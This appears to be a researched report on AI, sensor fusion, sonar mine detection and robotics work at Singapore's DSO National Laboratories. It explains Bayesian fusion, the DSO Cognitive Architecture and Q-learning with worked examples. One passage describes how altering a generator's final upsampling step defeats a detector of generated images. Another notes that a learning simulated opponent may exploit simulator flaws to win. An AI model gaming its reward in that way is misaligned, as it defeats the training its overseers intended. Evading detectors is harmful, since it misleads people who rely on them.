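The clearest example of vision research by DSO's own staff dates from 2020. Seah Chun Wei spent a research stay at the University of Massachusetts and wrote a paper with his host, Ming Shao, for ACM Multimedia, a conference on processing images, sound and video. Chieu gives its subject as multi-modal action recognition, which means identifying what a person is doing from several kinds of input, such as ordinary video with depth measurements or joint positions. Chieu's note does not include scores.

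DSO also funds vision research at universities. According to NTU's *Research Projects*, DSO gave Alex Kot S$531,600 for "Multi-Modal Deception Detection in Videos", which ran from 2021 to 2024. The project was probably about judging from people's faces, voices and words whether they are lying, the usual meaning of deception detection in this field, rather than about spotting doctored media. DSO also funded a one-year project on robust perception for low-power devices, which began in January 2024 and is listed on another university group's web page, *Our Research*.

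DSO's longest documented vision partnership is with Ngai-Man Cheung at the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). In *Research Program*, Cheung reports nearly a decade of collaboration, during which DSO received algorithms, models and know-how for use in defence. He doesn't identify the algorithms or the systems that use them. His research covers perception under noisy conditions and resistance to adversarial attacks, which are close to what DSO demonstrated in 2022, but no source connects him with that demonstration.

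Cheung's group has also worked on detecting AI-generated images. The SUTD Visual Computing Group lists two papers on the subject, one at a leading vision conference in 2021 and one at another in 2022. The 2021 paper examined a trace that seemed unavoidable in generated images. A generator builds a picture by repeatedly enlarging a small grid of numbers, which tends to give the finest details the wrong strength. Earlier researchers had used this trace to identify generated images with up to 99% accuracy. When Cheung's group slightly changed the last enlarging step in several generators, the trace largely disappeared and the new images got past a detector that relied on it. In the 2022 paper, the group found that detectors that work across many generators depend heavily on colour.

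The 2021 result is a good reason to be cautious about DSO's claim to detect manipulated media, because a detector that is nearly perfect on today's fakes can fail once forgers change their tools. Tham also doesn't specify in the report whether "manipulation" means edited photographs, generated images or videos with swapped faces, which leave different traces. The group doesn't connect either paper with DSO in its list, so neither is evidence of what DSO's software does.

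### Sonar and the M400

The M400 is a vehicle that searches for sea mines. In traditional mine hunting, a ship's crew steers a tethered vehicle and searches its sonar images by eye, and the short tether forces the ship closer to the mines. Goh Ing Nam, who led the M400 team, told Teo (2015, *RECOGNISING CONTRIBUTIONS IN DEFENCE SCIENCE*) that the M400 might need about four people, compared with about 30 for a mine-hunting ship. The 22 team members came from DSO and Microfine Materials Technologies, a local company that developed a piezoelectric sensor for the vehicle. Piezoelectric materials pick up sound by turning pressure into voltage. The team won a Defence Technology Prize in 2015.

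DSO has revealed more about the recognition software of Meredith, an underwater vehicle that it first tested at sea in 2012. *UNMANNED NAVAL MINE SEEKER* (Koh, 2014) describes a system that sorts objects into "mine" and "non-mine" during the mission and can send their positions to the operators by satellite. To develop it, DSO's scientists measured the echoes of various objects in Singapore's waters. Koh doesn't say whether the software learned from these measurements or applied rules that the scientists wrote. The M400 may be a version of Meredith, since at least one engineer, Ong Kai Wei, worked on both, but this is unconfirmed.

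Meredith carried a synthetic aperture sonar. An ordinary sonar needs a long row of receivers to separate objects close together. A synthetic aperture sonar matches the sharpness of a much longer row by combining echoes from many successive pulses as the vehicle moves. The software needs precise data on the vehicle's path to line up the echoes, so rough water can blur the image by shaking the vehicle. In Singapore's shallow sea, the sonar also picks up reflections from the surface and the bottom, as well as noise from the thousands of ships that pass through each day.

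Even a sharp image can be hard to classify. According to *Structural Prior Driven Regularized Deep Learning for Sonar Image Classification* (2020), some harmless objects look like mines, while a mine may be partly buried, lie at an unhelpful angle or blend into an uneven seabed. A classifier therefore needs examples of each type of mine in many positions and on many kinds of seabed. Blanford and Williams, in *Understanding model fidelity for training synthetic aperture sonar image classifiers*, note that such data are often limited and more can be too expensive to collect at sea. Simulated images can fill some of the gaps, but a network may learn quirks of the simulator that don't appear in real sonar images.

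Another remedy is transfer learning, in which engineers take a network that has learned general features from ordinary photographs and train it further on sonar images. *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists accuracies of 88%, 93% and 94.81% from three studies that used this method on different datasets. These are not DSO's results, and even a classifier with 95% accuracy may raise many false alarms when mines are rare. Suppose a vehicle finds 1,000 objects, of which five are mines, and its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the mines and 95% of everything else. The classifier will probably miss at most one mine, but it will also raise about 50 false alarms, each of which someone has to inspect.

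There are no published trial results for the M400's detection rate or false alarms. DSO's description of the vehicle gives no figures, and Koh calls Meredith's first sea trial successful without saying what it measured. The most detailed published performance figures are for Mercury, the commercial version of Meredith that ST Electronics launched in 2017. According to War Defence News (2017), a blog that reposted a report by the defence publication Jane's, Mercury can travel for 14 hours at 3 knots and drifts off course by 1 metre per kilometre without GPS. Accurate navigation helps a navy find a reported mine again, but it doesn't help determine whether the object is a mine.

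It is also unclear whether the M400 entered service. In 2015, iHLS's *What More Could Unmanned Systems Do* reported that it would be operational in two years. MINDEF's *Defence Technology Prize 2022 Team (Research & Development) Award Winner* (2022) credits a DSO-led team with an underwater vehicle that "significantly enhanced" the armed forces' capabilities, but doesn't name the vehicle. Marine Technology News' *Singapore Navy Deploys RTsys COMET-MCM AUVs for Mine Warfare* reported in July 2026 that the navy had publicly confirmed using a different vehicle for mine detection, the COMET-MCM from the French company RTsys. The navy may also use the M400 without having announced it.

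## Combining information, supporting decisions and guiding robots

A camera or sonar classifier supplies one piece of evidence about an object, but operators usually have several, such as a radar track, a blurred photograph and last week's report on the same vessel. Sensor fusion combines these into a single estimate, and DSO has worked on it for at least two decades. Gee Wah Ng, DSO's director of information exploitation in 2018, won MINDEF prizes for command and control systems (2002), radar surveillance (2005) and data fusion (2011).

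### Two sensors and one contact

Suppose 10% of the contacts in some area are hostile, so the odds that a new one is hostile are 1 to 9. Its radar reading is six times as likely to come from a hostile contact as from a harmless one. For its camera image, the ratio is four. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each piece of evidence:

$$\frac{P(H \mid r,c)}{P(\bar H \mid r,c)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\bar H)} \times \frac{P(r \mid H)}{P(r \mid \bar H)} \times \frac{P(c \mid r,H)}{P(c \mid r,\bar H)}$$

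Here $H$ means hostile, $\bar H$ harmless, $r$ the radar reading and $c$ the camera image. The last ratio measures the strength of the camera evidence once the radar reading is known. If the two sensors are independent given the contact's type, this ratio equals the camera's own ratio of four, and the odds that the contact is hostile are 24 to 9, a probability of about 73%. If the camera adds nothing new, the ratio is one and the odds are 6 to 9, a probability of 40%.

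"Independent given the contact's type" means that among harmless contacts, a suspicious radar reading doesn't make a suspicious image any more likely, and the same is true among hostile ones. This fails if both sensors mainly respond to size, because a large fishing boat will then look suspicious on both. A program that still multiplies by six and by four counts the boat's size twice as evidence.

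The error grows when one report reaches the operator by several routes. If the radar reading arrives directly and again in a neighbouring unit's summary, a program that doesn't detect the duplicate multiplies the odds by six twice and gets 80%. With a third copy it gets 96%, although the only evidence is still one radar reading.

*QCaption* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes late fusion, in which a system interprets each source separately and combines the results just before the decision, from early fusion, which merges the sources at the start. The radar and camera calculation is late fusion. An early fusion network that receives both raw signals could learn how much they overlap, but it needs many paired examples, and adding another sensor usually means retraining it.

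The readings also have to refer to the same moment. Sound takes about ten seconds to travel 3.4 kilometres. A helicopter flying at 60 metres a second covers 600 metres in that time, so a microphone at that distance detects the direction the helicopter was in ten seconds earlier, while a camera shows its current direction. Gee Wah Ng's page on dblp, an online index of computer science papers, lists several papers on tracking with such delays. One from 2016 is about tracking helicopters using sound and camera measurements that arrive out of order.

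### The DSO Cognitive Architecture

Tracking mostly combines measurements of the same few quantities. Combining a photograph, a rule and a table of probabilities is harder. The DSO Cognitive Architecture was an attempt to do this. Ng and colleagues call the difficulty a "diversity dilemma". Putting all knowledge in one format makes a system easier to maintain, but the format may not suit every problem. Specialised modules cover more problems but take a lot of engineering to connect.

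Their 2017 design keeps the specialised modules and gives each one a translator, which converts its results into a common format for a shared memory. The format is a factor graph, a way of writing one large function as a product of smaller ones. The radar and camera example would look like this:

$$P(h,r,c) = f_0(h)\, f_1(h,r)\, f_2(h,c)$$

The factor $f_0$ holds the starting probabilities for the contact's type $h$. For each type, $f_1$ holds the probability of each radar reading $r$, and $f_2$ holds the probability of each camera image $c$. The graph links every factor to the variables it uses. If the camera image also depends on the radar reading, $f_2$ must become $f_2(h,r,c)$, with an added link to $r$.

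The modules run in parallel, so the system needs a way to decide which result they should all work on next. Ng and colleagues took theirs from global workspace theory, psychologist Bernard Baars's account of consciousness, in which many unconscious processes compete and the winner's content becomes available to all the others. In the DSO design, a cycle goes as follows:

1. The system gives candidate results an activation level, a number for how relevant each one is to the task.
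2. Several attention processes, each responsible for one subject, pick the best candidate in their own area and send it to a central competition.
3. The first candidate to arrive opens a temporary buffer, which closes when a timer runs out or the buffer is full.
4. The candidate with the highest activation wins, and the system broadcasts it to all the modules. It rejects new candidates in the meantime.

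Speed therefore matters as well as relevance, because a slow module with a better answer can miss the competition. How the designers calculate activation also matters a lot. Ng and colleagues say only that the criteria depend on the problem, leaving one of the hardest parts of building such a system unresolved.

In one example, the system captions a photograph of a group of people. Vision modules recognise individual persons, and a module with simple rules infers "people" and "crowd". If this inference wins the competition, an ontology (a network of related concepts) receives it and connects "people" with "gather", then with "feasts" and "pizza". A module called D'Brain calculates which associations are most probable and picks "home", "socializing" and "living room". The rules and ontology use these to add more concepts. Meanwhile, a language generator writes sentences from the broadcasts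 it has received, scores them and offers the top three as captions. The modules don't run in a fixed order, so another photograph could lead to a different sequence.

D'Brain uses Bayesian networks, which record how some variables affect the probabilities of others. It joins small networks on different subjects and can use context to discard false recognitions. Suppose an object detector reports a horse, and such a report is 20 times as likely when there is a horse as when there isn't one. If one living-room photograph in 1,000 contains a horse, the report raises the chance to only about 2%, and D'Brain could reasonably discard it. If one field photograph in five contains a horse, the same report raises the chance to 83%.

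But the context came from the same photograph. If the system infers a living room partly because it detected a pizza, then becomes surer of the pizza because the setting is a living room, it has counted the same evidence twice. A similar problem is well known in factor graphs, where the standard method for calculating probabilities passes messages between neighbouring parts of the graph. The method is exact if the graph has no loops, but in a loop a message can return to its origin and be treated as new evidence. Ng and colleagues don't discuss how their design would prevent this when modules keep broadcasting to one another.

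### What became of the architecture

Ng and colleagues hoped the design would bring them "a step closer to a cognitive architecture that produces human-like intelligence". The captioning example is weak evidence for that, because they worked through only one photograph and reported no scores. D'Brain already existed, and earlier versions of the architecture had been used for scene understanding and mobile surveillance, but the full new design was still in development.

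DSO researchers reported a working version in 2018. They tested it on a traffic control problem and found that the enhanced architecture improved performance. This shows that the modules can do something useful together, which the captioning example did not establish. The system is still far from general intelligence, since a program can manage traffic well without being able to do anything else. The gain supports the broadcast mechanism only if the comparison system had the same modules without the broadcasts.

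Du and Ng (2020), in *Towards Dynamic Process Composition in the DSO Cognitive Architecture*, addressed a problem with running everything in parallel. A module may finish a calculation just as a broadcast arrives that leads it to a contradictory answer, and both answers can then spread through the system. Their remedy was to plan the chain of modules before running it. Each process has a label for the types of data it needs and the type it produces. If $A_p$ is the set of types that process $p$ needs and $Arg_t$ is the set available at step $t$, the process is ready when

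$$A_p \subseteq Arg_t$$

Its output type then joins the available set, which may make other processes ready, and the planner continues until it reaches the target type. In one example, a system looks for unusual movement in a crowd. It starts with detected objects, labelled regions of the image and clusters of motion, chains processes to form hypotheses about what is abnormal, and then plans another chain to test them.

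Matching types only guarantees that the pieces fit together. If a process needs a list of people, the planner will accept any list of people, even the wrong one. Du and Ng therefore added a component that keeps track of the situation. For example, "run" and "walk" need the same inputs, so matching types cannot rule out running when a robot is in a slow crowd. They called the framework preliminary and reported no measurements.

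The 2020 paper is the latest on the architecture in the dblp lists of its main researchers. Gee Wah Ng's last paper on it is from 2018, and Khin Hua Ng's list ends with the 2020 paper. DSO may have dropped the project, continued it without publishing, or used parts of it elsewhere.

Gee Wah Ng moved to the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which develops technology for the police and other home-affairs services. HTX's *Walking the journey with those he mentors* describes him as a DSO staff member attached to the agency. HTX (2024) credits the team he directs there with QCaption, a tool that describes images and videos for police officers.

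QCaption does a similar job to the 2017 captioning example in a much simpler way. In the main version, a program picks eight frames from a video, a model trained on images and text describes each one, and a language model merges the descriptions. The steps run in a fixed order, with no competition or broadcast. Wang and colleagues compared QCaption with Video-LLaVA, a single model trained to handle both images and videos. On cooking videos, QCaption scored 28.7 and Video-LLaVA 19.9 on a measure of overlap with captions written by people. On questions about videos of human activities, QCaption's accuracy was 63.3% and Video-LLaVA's 42.5%, as judged by ChatGPT. The 2017 paper lacked measured gains of this kind, but HTX and Nanyang Technological University staff did the QCaption work, so these gains don't count as results for DSO's architecture.

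### Planning, infrastructure and simulated opponents

Decision support gives people analysis or options and leaves the choice to them. DSO and its partners have named mission planning as one such use for the language model built with Mistral, but have published little about what the model would do. It could plausibly find the relevant facts in long documents, such as the load limits of bridges on a convoy's route, and draft several plans. But a language model can write a convincing plan that sends a 60-tonne tank across a bridge with a 40-tonne limit. Ordinary software could catch that error by comparing each vehicle's weight with each bridge's limit, provided the limits had been extracted correctly.

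DSO National Laboratories gives the purpose of its infrastructure modelling as finding vulnerabilities, reducing disruption and supporting "high-level decision-making".

An invented case shows why the connections between systems matter. A power failure cuts electricity to a telephone exchange with four hours of battery power and a pumping station with six hours of water in its tank. The repair crew can restore power in five hours if the telephone network is working, but the work takes three times as long without it. The batteries run out after four hours, so the last hour of work takes three. Power returns after seven hours, an hour after the tank has run dry. One more hour of battery power at the exchange would have prevented the water shortage.

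A computer can work this out with simple arithmetic, and DSO doesn't say whether its models use machine learning. Finding the dependencies is the difficult part. If nobody has recorded that the repair crew relies on the telephone network, the model will wrongly show the water supply as safe.

The closest public example to wargaming is a program called Intelligent Computer Generated Forces, which controls simulated adversaries in training. According to MINDEF, it adapts and learns by a variant of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from rewards. In a common version, called Q-learning, the program keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of how good action $a$ is in situation $s$, and corrects it after each attempt:

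$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[R + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

$R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the new situation, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Suppose a simulated pilot's rating for a turn is 0.2. The turn brings no immediate reward but leads to a situation whose best action is rated 0.8. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\alpha$ at 0.1, the rating of the turn rises to 0.252. After many fights, the program learns which early moves tend to lead to a win.

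MINDEF describes the resulting opponents as "realistic and challenging", but these aims can conflict. A program that learns only to win may exploit a flaw in the simulator or use tactics that no real pilot would risk, and trainees could learn the wrong lessons. A useful test would train one group against the learning program and another against scripted opponents, then compare how both groups perform against experienced human pilots. MINDEF's citation doesn't include such results. dblp lists a 2010 paper by Ah-Hwee Tan and Gee Wah Ng on combining reinforcement learning with explicitly stated knowledge. That approach might help keep an opponent's behaviour realistic, but the citation doesn't connect the paper to these opponents.

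The same citation credits Ng with an intelligence system that cut the air force's time for "flight analysis" from hours to minutes. This is one of the few measured benefits that MINDEF has reported for a DSO system. An error rate would make the figure more informative, since a faster analysis that misses more could leave the air force worse off.

### Robots that map, land and work in teams

A robot has to keep combining information while it moves. DSO's Harrier, an uncrewed ground vehicle, maps unknown terrain as it goes. This is difficult because the map depends on the vehicle's position, which has to be worked out from the map. The usual approach is to estimate both together.

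Suppose the vehicle's wheel sensors put it 10 metres from a wall, with a variance (the average squared error) of 1, and its laser measures 9.4 metres, with a variance of 0.25. If the errors are independent, the best estimate weights each figure by one divided by its variance. The laser counts four times as much, giving an estimate of 9.52 metres with a variance of 0.2. Small errors still build up over a long drive. When the vehicle recognises a place it has visited before, it can correct its estimate of the whole route since that visit, but mistaking one corridor for another will badly distort the map.

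The vehicle also has to decide where it can drive. Laser distances alone may make tall grass look like a wall, while a camera may not distinguish a shallow puddle from a deep hole. One 2014 paper on Gee Wah Ng's list combines laser and camera data to label the parts of a scene, and another identifies continuous areas that a vehicle can cross. The list has no paper on navigation for uncrewed vessels, though other DSO groups may have worked on it.

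DSO National Laboratories says its self-landing aircraft, the V15, has "class-leading" performance, but gives no figures for range, endurance or landing accuracy to compare with those of other small aircraft.

Robots in a team can share their maps and cover more ground, but they can also count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one robot sends another its estimate of a landmark's position, with a variance of 0.2. The second robot has not seen the landmark and sends the same estimate back. If the first robot treats this as an independent measurement, its calculated variance falls to 0.1, and to 0.05 after another round trip, even though neither robot has measured anything new.

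One solution is to attach a record of the original measurements to every message, but these records grow as the team does. Another, called covariance intersection, assumes that the estimates may overlap. For two estimates of a single number with variances $V_1$ and $V_2$, it gives the combination a variance $V$ as follows:

$$\frac{1}{V} = \frac{w}{V_1} + \frac{1-w}{V_2}, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

If both variances are 0.2, $V$ stays at 0.2 however often the robots exchange messages. However, the team also gains no certainty when two robots have made independent measurements. DSO's research with university partners covers teams of robots, and its 2017 demonstration paired an aircraft with a ground vehicle, but the public descriptions don't explain how the machines shared their estimates.

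### Testing and human responsibility

Singapore officials have expressed support for international norms on military AI and have described work on verifying autonomous systems, which they attribute to DSTA. DSO's short descriptions of its information and robotics work don't cover how it tests AI systems or who is responsible for their mistakes.

In a technical passage, DSO researchers Du and Ng warn that any process in a planned chain can run into errors, so the system has to monitor the chain and, if necessary, plan another. They also suggest borrowing from program verification, which uses mathematical methods to check that software behaves as specified. In 2020 these were ideas for future work.

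Field trials can expose unexpected problems. HTX reports that darkness and flashing lights at a dance music festival in 2022 made a crowd counter less accurate. Gee Wah Ng's team at HTX had developed the counter, which used live video from drones. DSO has not published a comparable account of a failed trial, although it may well keep such records privately.

One good test of a fusion system is to collect all the contacts it rated about 73% likely to be hostile and count how many really were. If only about 40% were, the system may be counting evidence twice, as in the radar and camera example. The test needs many contacts whose true type was later confirmed, and in peacetime few of them will be hostile. Exercises and simulations can supply more, but simulated contacts are useful only if the simulated sensors make the same mistakes together that real ones do.

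Leaving the decision to a person doesn't solve this by itself. An officer who sees only "73% hostile" can't tell that the camera added nothing, and may have only seconds to decide. If the display also shows that both alarms depend on the vessel's size, the officer can ask for a different kind of evidence, such as a radio call, before acting.
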